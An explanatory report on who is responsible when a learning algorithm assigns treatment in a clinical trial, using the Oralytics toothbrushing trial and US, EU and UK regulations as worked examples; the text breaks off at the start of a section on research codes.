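# Duties to trial participants when an algorithm chooses their treatment

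## What does it mean for an algorithm to choose treatment in a trial?

In a clinical trial, researchers assign people to one or more treatments, following a plan written in advance, to learn how those treatments affect their health. The treatment may be a drug, an operation, a device or a course of counselling. Usually the plan or a clinician's judgement determines what each person gets. In some trials, a program, here called a treatment algorithm, now makes that choice, often many times for each participant, and no clinician reviews the choices before they take effect. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists trials of such programs for physical activity, weight loss, medication adherence, chronic pain, cannabis use and smoking. The people responsible for the algorithm still have duties to the participants,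 but it is hard to say what those duties are.

### Who runs a trial, and what binds them

The sponsor is the organisation that takes responsibility for starting, managing or financing a trial, such as a drug company, university or public agency. The investigator is the person responsible for conducting the trial at a particular site and for the participants there. Before anyone enrols, an independent committee has to approve the study. This committee is called an institutional review board in the United States and a research ethics committee in most other countries; this report uses "review board" for both. Larger or riskier trials often add a safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who examine the data as they accumulate and may advise stopping the trial.

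The standard roles in a trial were not defined with software developers in mind. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which one team maintained the learning algorithm, another the phone app and a third the server that connected them, while an outside company supplied the sensor data.

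In ordinary care, a doctor picks the treatment that seems best for the patient and changes it if it isn't working. A trial exists to produce knowledge that will mostly help other people later, so the protocol (the written plan) restricts what the doctor may do, chance often determines who gets which treatment, and participants may undergo tests that don't benefit them. The usual defence of assigning treatment by chance is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty, usually in the expert community, about which treatment is better. If the experts can't tell, nobody is knowingly giving a participant the worse option.

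In the United States the standard statement of research ethics is the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Congress had set up the commission after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The commissioners named three principles:

- **Respect for persons** means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. The demand for informed consent comes from here.
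- **Beneficence** means avoiding harm, and making the balance of benefits over risks as good as possible.
- **Justice** concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and therefore how researchers choose their participants.

The commissioners also distinguished practice, which aims only at the well-being of the individual patient, from research, which aims at general knowledge. They said the two can occur together, but that any activity with an element of research needs review. A treatment algorithm that learns during the trial clearly combines the two, since a single choice can be both an attempt to help the participant and a small experiment on them.

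In *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), Ezekiel Emanuel, David Wendler and Christine Grady, bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, set out seven requirements for ethical clinical research. The research must have social or scientific value, use scientifically valid methods, select participants fairly and have a favourable balance of risk and benefit. Independent people must review it, participants must give informed consent, and researchers must continue to respect participants after enrolment, for instance by guarding their privacy, letting them withdraw and monitoring their welfare. They argued that consent alone does not make research ethical, so a badly designed study is unethical even if every participant agrees to it.

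An algorithm makes the fourth requirement harder to check. A review board assessing a fixed dose knows what every participant on that dose will get. When a learning algorithm chooses the treatment, the board is approving a procedure, so it needs to consider everything the procedure could choose, including for participants very different from those its developers had in mind.

### The algorithm as treatment and the algorithm as allocator

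"AI in clinical trials" covers two different jobs. Some algorithms help run the trial. They search medical records for eligible patients, predict who will drop out, or adjust the odds of assignment as results come in so that more new participants join the arm that is doing better (an arm is one of the groups being compared). Other algorithms are the treatment under test, or part of it. Trella and colleagues classify their own algorithm as part of the intervention rather than part of the method for testing it.

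An algorithm that is itself the treatment being tested is easy to confuse with one that only assigns treatments, because both often use "bandit" methods, which balance trying out options against sticking with the one that has worked best so far. A good way to tell them apart is by what a hospital would use after the trial. If it would keep using the algorithm, the algorithm was the treatment, but if it would adopt drug A and delete the algorithm, the algorithm only assigned treatments.

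An allocator typically makes one choice about each participant, at enrolment, and the participant then receives drug A or drug B in the normal way under a doctor's supervision. A treatment algorithm keeps choosing after enrolment, so if it makes a mistake on day 40, a participant gets the wrong treatment that day.

Only some treatment algorithms learn. *Advancing mHealth with artificial intelligence*, from the University of Michigan research centre d3c, contrasts standard phone-based interventions, which follow fixed rules about when to send support, with "personalised" ones, which revise their rules using data from their users. Revising the rules during a trial, using data from its participants, is called online learning.

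### One decision in Oralytics

The best-documented example of online learning in a trial is Oralytics, a phone app that works with a sensor-equipped toothbrush and encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush better. The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), whose review board approved it. Each person took part for 70 days and had two decision points a day, which are moments when the algorithm chooses an action for one participant. These came an hour before the person's usual morning and evening brushing, for a total of 140 decisions per person and roughly 11,000 in all. The trial had one arm, so the algorithm chose actions for every participant. A storage error ruined the data of seven participants, and the published analyses cover the other 72.

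At each decision point the algorithm chooses whether to send an encouraging message. If it chooses to send one, a separate program draws the message at random from a bank of gift offers, charity gifts, questions and feedback on brushing.

The algorithm has little to go on:

- whether it is morning or evening;
- how well the person has brushed over the past week, with recent sessions counting for more;
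- how many prompts the person has had over the past week, weighted in the same way;
- whether the person opened the app the day before.

These inputs would not distinguish someone who forgets to brush from someone with a sore mouth. The developers used few inputs because 140 noisy observations per person aren't enough to fit a complex model.

A policy is the rule that turns this information into a treatment or, as here, into a probability of each treatment. The Oralytics policy starts from a linear model, in which the predicted benefit of a prompt is a weighted sum of the inputs. The algorithm keeps a best estimate of each weight and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Together, these estimates and uncertainties give a bell curve for the benefit of prompting this person at this moment. The curve is centred on the best estimate of the benefit, and its width shows how uncertain that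 estimate is.

As an invented example, suppose the estimated benefit of a prompt for one participant on one evening is 2 seconds of brushing, with a standard deviation of 4. Zero benefit lies half a standard deviation below the centre of the bell curve (2 ÷ 4 = 0.5), and about 69% of the curve lies above that point, so the probability that the prompt helps is about 0.69. The algorithm in effect tosses a weighted coin and sends the prompt with roughly that probability. This rule, called Thompson sampling, sets the chance of taking an action equal to the current probability that it is the best one.

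About three times in ten, this participant gets no prompt even though the best guess is that a prompt would help. This is exploration, which means choosing a treatment partly to learn its effect, and not because it looks best for this participant. The algorithm explores less as its estimates become more precise. If more data left the estimate at 2 seconds but cut the standard deviation to 1, the probability of a prompt would rise to about 0.98.

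Oralytics used a smoothed version of the rule. Plain Thompson sampling amounts to drawing one possible benefit from the bell curve and prompting if it is above zero, which puts a sharp cliff at zero. In the appendix to Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, an S-shaped curve replaces the cliff. For a drawn benefit x, the chance of a prompt is

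ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c·exp(−b·x)]^k

and the algorithm averages this over the whole bell curve. Here b, c and k set the steepness and position of the curve, and L_min and L_max are a floor and a ceiling, which the team kept away from 0 and 1. If the floor were 0.2 and the ceiling 0.8 (again, numbers for illustration), then even an algorithm that was all but certain a prompt would help would hold it back at least one time in five.

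The smoothing makes the probabilities more likely to be the same if someone repeats the trial, and the floor and ceiling keep enough variation in the data for a statistician to work out afterwards whether prompts help. Both features serve the research, and because of the floor, a participant for whom prompts look useless will still get some. To protect participants, the team separately set upper and lower thresholds on the number of prompts each person received, which staff checked daily. These thresholds are a simple form of action limits, the bounds that a team sets before the trial on what its algorithm may do.

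### What the algorithm tries to maximise

An algorithm of this kind needs a number to aim at. This is the reward, which stands in for the participant's benefit. In Oralytics it begins with a score for brushing quality:

Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the number of seconds the person brushed and P the number of seconds they pressed too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. The cap at 180 stops the algorithm from gaining anything by encouraging people to over-brush.

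Left at that, the algorithm would tend to prompt too much. It is a "contextual bandit", a simple kind of learner that treats each decision as if it had no consequences for later ones. Yet a person who gets a message before every brushing will probably start ignoring them. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, dealt with this by subtracting a penalty, so that the reward is R = Q − C. The penalty C is zero when the algorithm sends nothing. When it sends a prompt, C has two parts:

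- a charge of ξ₁ if the person has been brushing well (a recent average above 111) and has had prompts at more than about half of recent decision points;
- a further charge of ξ₂ if the person has had prompts at more than about 80% of them, however well they brush.

The scientists on the team chose the thresholds and tuned the two penalties in simulation. In an invented example, the penalties are 20 and 40 seconds. Ana averages 120 seconds and Ben averages 40, and both have recently received prompts 60% of the time. One more prompt would reduce the algorithm's reward by 20 seconds for Ana and by nothing for Ben. If both had received prompts 85% of the time, the next prompt would reduce the reward by 60 seconds for Ana and 40 for Ben. After its next update, the algorithm will rate prompts to people in Ana's situation as less worthwhile and send fewer of them.

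This is sensible engineering, but C encodes the scientists' belief about when people get fed up, not a measurement of annoyance, and it treats being fed up as a problem because of its effect on later brushing. The team was open that the penalised reward was a surrogate, and still judged the algorithm by brushing quality itself. Brushing quality is in turn a stand-in for healthy teeth, and a 70-day trial is too short to show much about those. So the claim that the algorithm "chooses what is best for the participant" holds only as far as the reward tracks brushing quality and brushing quality tracks dental health. For toothbrushing, both substitutions look fine to me by the standards of health research. For a treatment with serious side effects, the choice of reward would deserve as much scrutiny as the choice of dose.

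### Learning from everybody at once

Every Sunday at 4 a.m. California time, the algorithm re-estimated its weights from all participants' data so far, and the new policy applied to everyone for the week. Learning one shared policy from everyone's data, instead of one policy per person, is called pooling. Two people could get different treatment because their recent brushing or app use differed, but people with the same four inputs had the same odds of each treatment, however differently they had responded to earlier prompts.

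The algorithm had no trial data to learn from when the first participants started, so it needed a starting guess, which the team built from a pilot with nine usable participants. The algorithm chose by that guess alone until the first Sunday after the fifteenth person had started. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, expected this period to last about five weeks. The guess's central estimate was that a prompt would add 53 seconds for a person who had opened the app the day before and nothing for a person who hadn't, with wide uncertainty around both figures.

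The trial data contradicted part of this. Trella and colleagues re-ran the trial many times in simulation, removing the benefit of prompts for one type of situation at a time, to see which of the algorithm's apparent lessons could be flukes. One lesson that held up was that prompts work in the evening for people who are brushing badly, have had few prompts lately and did not open the app the day before. Another was that prompts do not work in the morning for people who already brush nearly well enough, have had prompts fairly often and did open the app. A third pattern looked just as convincing on a graph but was consistent with chance. So the algorithm did learn, but anyone watching its estimates during the trial would have had trouble telling the real lessons from the noise.

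Pooling may have made little difference to participants. In simulations built from the trial's data, the pooled version produced an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, against 69.4 for a version that learned separately about each person. Pooling was also no worse for the people who brushed least. By contrast, in the ADAPT trial of physical activity, due to begin in autumn 2026, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, plan to learn a separate policy for each of 75 people over 36 weeks. They will start from earlier trial data and keep the probability of a prompt between 0.1 and 0.9. Thirty-six weeks gives an algorithm much more time to learn about each person than ten weeks does.

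### Two other cases, and a scale

Algorithms also control treatments that are riskier than toothbrushing prompts. In automated insulin systems for people with type 1 diabetes, for example, a program uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the flow from an insulin pump every few minutes. In most of these systems, the wearer still has to enter meals and confirm the extra dose.

The other is a small trial at the Hadassah Medical Center in Jerusalem. Lehmann, Azmanov and colleagues (2026), in *A feasibility open-label clinical trial utilizing second-generation artificial intelligence*, gave five people with Parkinson's disease an app that varied when they took levodopa, the standard drug. The app picked times at random, within windows agreed with each patient's doctor and under a daily maximum. Despite the title, the program did not learn from the patients.

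How much these three systems do on their own is a separate matter from how clever they are. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published on 24 November, propose a five-level scale of clinical autonomy:

| Level | Name | Who releases the action |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A person; the system only informs |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A person, who may take the system's advice |
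| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | A person, who approves an action the system has prepared |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system, within set bounds |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system, with the widest and most adaptable authority |

The most important boundary here is between A2 and A3. Up to A2, a person approves each treatment decision before it takes effect (case-by-case authorisation), whereas from A3 upwards decisions take effect without that approval. Liu and Liu apply the scale to a particular task and action in its setting, so a single device can sit at more than one level.

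Insulin systems show why that is a good idea. The minute-by-minute adjustment of the flow is A3, while a mealtime dose that the wearer confirms is A2. (The person confirming is the patient and not a clinician, which is a peculiarity of diabetes care.)

The Parkinson's app is harder to classify. Its schedule was an A3 action because the app issued it each day, patients were meant to follow it, and the doctor had approved the windows but not the times. It could be called advice (A1) only on the ground that the app didn't give patients the tablets itself.

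Oralytics seems to fit A3 best. It is at least A3 because nobody approved the prompts one by one. It also rewrote its own policy every week, which is an argument for A4, but its choices never grew beyond sending or not sending a message twice a day. A later version that could add new kinds of treatment or change its own schedule would be classified differently.

All three examples are at A3 for their main action, but the scale should not be read as a measure of danger. An unnecessary prompt from Oralytics briefly irritates the participant, whereas too much insulin overnight can kill. The review *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026) treats autonomy and impact as two separate axes and ties the strictness of oversight to the combination.

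## Which laws and review bodies govern such a trial?

In the US, EU and UK, the rules that apply to a trial depend on who funds the research, what the software is for, whether the study also tests a drug, and how seriously a participant could be harmed. They do not depend on how much the algorithm does on its own, so two trials at the same level of autonomy can get very different scrutiny. One may need approval only from a single review board, while the other also needs a national regulator's agreement before anyone enrols.

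### United States: is it research on human subjects?

The basic US rules are called the Common Rule, which some twenty federal departments and agencies have adopted. The version used by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is Title 45, Part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46).

The Common Rule binds research that those agencies conduct or fund, and many universities choose to apply it to everything their staff do. If a study tests a drug or a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on consent and review boards, which apply whoever pays. This leaves a gap. A company whose wellness app is not a medical device can run a learning algorithm on its customers at its own expense, exploration included, and no federal rule obliges it to consult a review board. (A few states, Maryland among them, have extended the federal protections to privately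 funded research.)

A good way through the US rules is the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025). The MRCT Center, a research-policy group at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard, wrote it with WCG, a company that runs commercial review boards, and a task force from hospitals, universities, drug companies and Google DeepMind. It is guidance with no legal force, and it covers US law only. It takes a review board through seven questions, which in short form are:

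1. Is the activity research?
2. Does it involve human participants?
3. Is the AI the intervention, or does it only help to administer the research?
4. Does the protocol give enough detail about the algorithm's origin and intended use?
5. Has anyone analysed the risks?
6. Does the study qualify for an exemption?
7. Does it carry more than minimal risk?

A clinical trial plainly counts as research under the Common Rule, which defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. But if a hospital uses a learning algorithm to send reminders to its own patients, purely to improve its own service, the project usually doesn't count as research, according to the MRCT Center, unless the hospital means to apply the lessons more widely. The hospital's algorithm might randomize the same kind of patients with the same probabilities as an algorithm in a trial.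 The difference lies in what the staff intend to do with the knowledge, so a patient's exposure to exploration doesn't determine whether a board has to review the project.

The definition of a human subject includes a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through an intervention or interaction. Sending someone messages to change their behaviour is an intervention, so trial participants who receive such messages are human subjects.

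Question 3 roughly matches the distinction between an algorithm that is the treatment and one that only assigns treatments. The framework's examples of administration are tasks like recruiting participants, transcribing interviews and drafting documents. A footnote groups software that directly influences the intervention with software that is the intervention. So an algorithm that changes participants' odds of getting drug A or drug B probably gets the fuller review too.

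A board first looks at the algorithm itself in Questions 4 and 5. If the protocol lacks detail, the board should ask the team for the algorithm's stage of development, intended use and validation. The framework's three stages, discovery, translation (which includes validation) and deployment, come from earlier work by Tamiko Eto and co-authors. In *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) concede that AI development is iterative and that review boards struggle to keep up.

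Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial, used online learning, so nobody could have validated the policy it used in week twenty before week one. The trial was therefore in translation and deployment at once. The MRCT Center's framework includes a question about what checks will keep the outputs reliable if the team is still training the AI during the study, but it leaves the board to judge what counts as a good answer.

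### Exempt, minimal risk or neither

Some research on human subjects is exempt from ordinary board review. A team with a prompting algorithm is most likely to be tempted by the exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". These must be "brief in duration, harmless, painless, not physically invasive" and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the investigator must have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing.

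Oralytics looks benign, but it wouldn't qualify for the exemption for benign behavioral interventions. The intervention may not be brief enough, since each message takes seconds to read but the intervention ran for 70 days per person, and it's arguable which of these has to be brief. More clearly, the exemption covers only information that adults give through spoken or written responses, including typing, or through audiovisual recording, and data from a toothbrush's motion sensor is neither. Trella and colleagues report that the UCLA board approved the consent procedures as well as the protocol. The team also registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov.

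If an app ran for one week and participants typed in how long they had brushed, the team might well persuade its university that the study was exempt. No board member would then have to review the learning algorithm, even if it were the same one used in Oralytics.

If a study isn't exempt, the next test is whether it poses minimal risk, meaning that the harm or discomfort investigators anticipate is no more likely or severe than what people encounter in daily life or routine examinations. A minimal-risk study may qualify for expedited review, in which one or more experienced board members decide without a meeting of the full board, if its procedures are on a list that HHS publishes. Riskier studies go to the full board.

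To decide whether a trial of a treatment algorithm is minimal risk, the board has to compare the risks of daily life with those of the worst sequence of choices the algorithm's action limits allow. Oralytics probably still qualifies, since the worst it could do is send a great many unwanted messages or none at all, but an algorithm that doses insulin can't.

### Is the software a device, or is this a drug trial?

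It makes sense to settle the FDA questions before the seven questions, which leave out the FDA. A team whose study qualifies for an exemption at question 6 may document that and, in most cases, stop there, before reaching the device questions in a later part of the MRCT Center framework. But the exemption comes from the Common Rule, and the FDA's own regulations don't contain it. If the study investigates a medical device, the FDA's rules still require a review board.

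Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. In 2016, Congress excluded some software from that definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease.

Another exclusion from device status covers decision-support software that meets four conditions listed in the MRCT framework. Two of these are that the software must be for supporting a health professional's decision, and that the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software. A program that treats patients with no clinician in between can't meet either condition. So although the autonomy scale of Liu and Liu doesn't mention it, software can no longer qualify for this exclusion once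 it moves from A2 to A3, where decisions start to take effect without a person's approval.

If the software is a device, the study may need an investigational device exemption (IDE), which is the FDA's permission under 21 CFR 812 to test an unapproved device on people. The requirements depend on whether the device poses a significant risk, meaning a potential for serious risk to participants' health, safety or welfare. The sponsor judges the risk first, the review board can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision.

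- For a significant-risk device, the sponsor must apply to the FDA and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The review board must approve the study too.
- For a nonsignificant-risk device, there is no application. The sponsor needs the board's approval and must meet a shorter list of duties on labelling, consent, monitoring and records.

In the second case the review board is the only outside body that has to read the protocol.

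A study of a drug falls under 21 CFR 312 and may need an investigational new drug application (IND), again with a 30-day wait. Studies of drugs already on the market don't need an IND if they meet several conditions. The hard one for treatment algorithms is that the route, dose, patient group and other factors must not significantly increase the drug's risks. An algorithm that adjusts the dose or its timing changes one of these factors.

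### The 2022 warning from the government's own advisers

The best-known official comment on AI and review boards is *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), by the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the head of HHS. The committee concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants' rights and welfare.

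The committee was mostly writing about the reuse of existing data, such as medical records and social media posts, rather than about treatment algorithms. HHS wrote the exemptions for such research before large-scale data mining was common. The people in the data often never learn of the research, and removing their names protects them less than it used to, because researchers can combine datasets and identify them again. When a study collects its own data, as in the development of mobile health devices, the committee expected participants to have the protection of consent. By that standard, participants in a trial like Oralytics are already better protected than most people whose data go into AI research.

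The opinion still matters for treatment algorithms because they need data to start from, and some teams will have no pilot or earlier trial to draw on. Such a team could train its starting policy on hospital records under the exemption that worried the committee, and the patients in those records would have no say.

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) complained that the Common Rule bars review boards from weighing the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which most boards would take to rule out harms to groups. When an algorithm pools participants' data to choose treatments, some of those harms fall on the participants themselves. For example, the shared policy may serve older participants badly because most of the data come from younger ones. A board can count that harm like any other because the older people are research subjects.

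The committee also accepts that collecting data solely to check an algorithm isn't research, but only if the algorithm will never be used outside that dataset. In its view, building a tool for other people is like developing a diagnostic test and deserves the same oversight.

HHS does not seem to have issued anything firmer for review boards by mid-2025. The committee's recommendations are not binding, and in June 2025 the MRCT Center still listed this opinion as the department's guideline on the subject and argued that boards needed more specific tools. The FDA has issued draft guidance on AI in device software and in drug development, but it is written for companies preparing submissions to the agency. The task force behind the MRCT framework has since turned to AI in the running of trials, according to the MRCT Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Clinical Research*. The 2025 framework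 is probably still the most detailed US guidance for a board reviewing an algorithm that chooses treatment.

### European Union: trial law and device law

A study team in the EU follows one of two main legal routes. One is the Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014), which covers studies of medicines. Roughly, a study is a clinical trial if it aims to establish a medicine's effects or safety and the team assigns patients to a treatment strategy in advance, outside normal practice. The sponsor files one application through an EU portal, and national authorities and ethics committees assess it. Lighter rules apply to low-intervention trials, in which doctors use authorised medicines in the approved or an evidence-based way and the study's own procedures add little risk.

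The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) covers clinical investigations of devices. It sorts devices into four main risk classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. For class I and non-invasive class II devices, the sponsor can usually start once the authority has validated the application, unless an ethics committee has given a negative opinion. Class III devices need the authority's explicit authorisation. Academic studies that aren't aimed at putting a device on the market follow a shorter set of EU requirements plus any that national law adds.

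If the software is neither a device nor part of a medicines study, neither regulation applies, and ethics review follows national rules, which vary between member states.

### Does the AI Act reach a trial at all?

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, but two provisions keep much research outside the Act. Both appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act.

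Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An algorithm that a university builds to answer one question and then deletes would qualify. Most treatment algorithms fit the exemption less easily, because they are tested so that clinics might use them afterwards. A team could argue that the version in the trial exists only for research. That argument is fair for a university but weak for a company with a launch date.

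Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing outside the laboratory to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act's requirements. A trial on patients takes place outside the laboratory, but its purpose is usually to find out whether people get healthier. On a narrow reading, most academic trials therefore aren't real-world testing, and Article 2(8) exempts them. On a broad reading, any trial whose data will later support a claim of conformity counts as real-world testing, which would include most trials run by manufacturers. The narrow reading seems to fit the definition better for academic work. No court appears to have ruled on which reading is correct.

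If a trial does count, Articles 60 and 61 apply. The provider must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The provider must also register the test and have qualified people oversee it. The test must finish within six months, with one possible extension of six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 also requires informed consent before the test begins, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* lists what participants must be told, including how to request such a reversal.

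Some of these conditions suit treatment algorithms badly. Oralytics ran for about ten months, so a high-risk system on that schedule would need the extension. The condition on reversal is a worse fit because, although people can ignore a phone message, they can't take back insulin that a pump has already delivered. For an insulin doser, the condition can only sensibly mean that someone can stop the next dose or treat the effects of the last one.

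As first enacted, Article 60 covered only systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, so it didn't cover medical devices as such (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 60*). In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, and the preamble names the Medical Device Regulation as one of these laws. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives the same interpretation. Since Article 61 applies to any test under Article 60, its consent rules now cover tests of devices too.

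The dates make this less straightforward than it sounds:

- On 27 July 2026 the amendments entered into force, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported.
- On 2 August 2026 the wider Article 60 began to apply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.
- On 2 August 2028 the rule that classifies AI in medical devices as high-risk begins to apply, along with the duties that follow from it.

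Article 60 already permits real-world testing of high-risk medical devices, but the provision that makes a device high-risk won't apply for almost two more years. This could mean that no device is legally high-risk yet, so Article 60 doesn't cover any. It could also mean that the legislators wanted manufacturers to be able to test early and prepare.

In practice the difference may be small for now. The main benefit of Article 60 to a manufacturer is that a test under it doesn't count as putting the system into service, and so doesn't trigger the high-risk duties. But those duties don't apply to devices until August 2028. Until then, trials are subject to the Medical Device Regulation and ethics committee review, and they will remain so afterwards because the amending law leaves other EU and national rules on testing in place.

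Even after 2028, the Act's rules for high-risk devices won't cover every device. A device is high-risk only if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most class I devices don't need that assessment, and Articles 60 and 61 won't apply to a trial of class I software that doesn't need it, unless the software also appears in Annex III.

### United Kingdom

The UK's revised rules for trials of medicines, the Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025, took effect on 28 April 2026. They put into law a single application, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and a research ethics committee review together. Some lower-risk trials can take a quicker notification route. The regulations have no special provisions for algorithms and cover a treatment algorithm only as part of how the trial uses the medicine.

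The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to devices. A manufacturer that wants to run a clinical investigation of a device that lacks the required conformity marking must notify the MHRA at least 60 days before starting and obtain a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. Northern Ireland applies the EU device regulation instead.

The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act. The MHRA treats software with a medical purpose as a device whether or not it uses AI, and it has preferred guidance and a supervised testing programme, the AI Airlock, to a separate regime for AI trials. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) describes the agency as keen to stay aligned with European rules. Its review of 56 sources from regulators and journals found that expectations for AI devices still differ between jurisdictions.

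A British version of Oralytics would involve no medicine and arguably no medical device, so it would probably be reviewed only by a research ethics committee and through the health service's own approval process.

### Three systems, classified

The three systems from the previous section come out very differently. This is how the law would probably treat a new trial of each:

| System | United States | European Union | Main uncertainty |
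|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrushing prompts | Common Rule review, probably minimal risk; if a device, nonsignificant risk | National ethics rules; if a device, probably class I | Healthy habits or disease prevention? |
| Insulin doser | Significant-risk device, so an IDE, unless the FDA has cleared it for that use | Class III device; high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028 if it is AI | Is the controller an "AI system"? |
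| Parkinson's dose variation | Drug study; an IND depends on added risk; the app is probably a device | Probably a clinical trial of a medicine; the app is probably a device too | Does the dose vary, or only the timing? |

Whether the toothbrushing software counts as a medical device depends on its purpose. Encouraging people to brush is close to promoting a healthy lifestyle, but the team recruited people at risk of dental disease from dental clinics, and the reason to brush is to prevent that disease. US law treats even a powered toothbrush as a class I device. The EU similarly applies its device rules to software for preventing disease but not to software for well-being. Developers can influence the classification through the claims they make for a product, which is a slightly uncomfortable basis for deciding how much protection participants get, though the stakes in this case are low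 enough that it hardly matters.

The insulin doser's class is the clearest of the three. The Medical Device Regulation lists closed-loop systems, which measure and treat without a person in between, as an example of class III devices. The class applies to the whole device, so the doser stays in class III even though the wearer confirms mealtime doses, a function that ranks lower on the autonomy scale.

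The AI Act may not apply to every insulin controller. Its definition of an AI system covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Many insulin controllers use conventional control engineering, with formulas written in advance, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is inference. A controller that learned its dosing policy from data would clearly meet the definition.

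The Parkinson's app is the hardest case. Neither US nor EU law applied to the real trial, which the team registered with the Israeli Ministry of Health. If someone repeated it in Boston, two facts would favour an exemption from the investigational new drug (IND) requirement. Levodopa is already on the market, and the protocol capped each patient's daily total at what they took before.

The wide dosing windows could have added risk. One patient's first dose fell between 7 and 9 a.m. and the second between noon and 2 p.m., so the gap between them could be anywhere from three to seven hours. This patient's symptoms returned when the drug wore off. Whether such a gap significantly increases the risk is a medical judgement, and a cautious sponsor would ask the FDA.

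The published account also leaves unclear whether the app varies dosages as well as times. Lehmann and colleagues write in their abstract that it varies both, but they describe only times in their methods section. A regulator would need to know which is correct, since random dose sizes make the question of risk much more serious.

In the EU, the same study would probably count as a clinical trial of a medicine, because it aimed to find out whether patients responded better to levodopa. The app that set the schedule would probably count as a medical device, and the sponsor would then have to satisfy both sets of rules.

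The AI Act would probably not apply to an app that picks prompt times at random, because such an app infers nothing from its input. Oralytics, which uses data to estimate when prompts help, fits the Act's definition of an AI system far better.

### The learning rule that nobody has to review

None of these regimes requires anyone to review the learning rule, which includes the reward, the starting guess, how much the algorithm explores, whose data it pools and how often it updates. A US review board must find that the research design is sound and that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable in relation to the benefits. It can examine the learning rule under any of these criteria, and a good board would, but it can also approve the study without doing so.

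The MRCT Center comes closest to addressing such trials. It asks boards to find out whether an algorithm is "locked" or keeps learning, what limits its adaptation, and what change in performance would require another review. But in the Oralytics case, a board could get satisfactory answers to all of these questions without hearing about the penalty for prompting, which influenced who got messages.

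The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs. The rule concerns systems already on the market or in service, and it takes effect for medical devices in August 2028. UK law has no comparable rule.

This is defensible because regulators scale their scrutiny to the danger, and the most dangerous algorithms do get a technical review by another route. A federal review of the rewards in a toothbrushing trial would bring little benefit. But a company that applies to the FDA to test an insulin doser has to describe the device and analyse its risks, and the agency's engineers can question any part of it.

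Review offers weaker protection for treatments such as support for people with chronic pain. The software may not count as a medical device, each message or phone call looks harmless, and the study can pass as minimal risk. Suppose the algorithm divides limited therapist time among participants and is rewarded for the average improvement across all of them. It may learn to give less time to people who respond slowly, who could well be the most ill. No single decision would look dangerous. A review board would see the problem only by examining the reward and the pooling across participants together, and few boards have a member who could do that. The Common Rule allows a board to invite an outside expert but doesn't require it.

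## Who answers for a decision that no clinician made?

The codes and regulations for trials always make a person or an organisation answerable for the decision. They assign duties to sponsors, investigators and review boards, and don't treat software as something that can hold a duty. It is less clear whether it's fair to hold these parties responsible for what a learning algorithm did, and whether they always know which duties are theirs.

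### What the research codes allow

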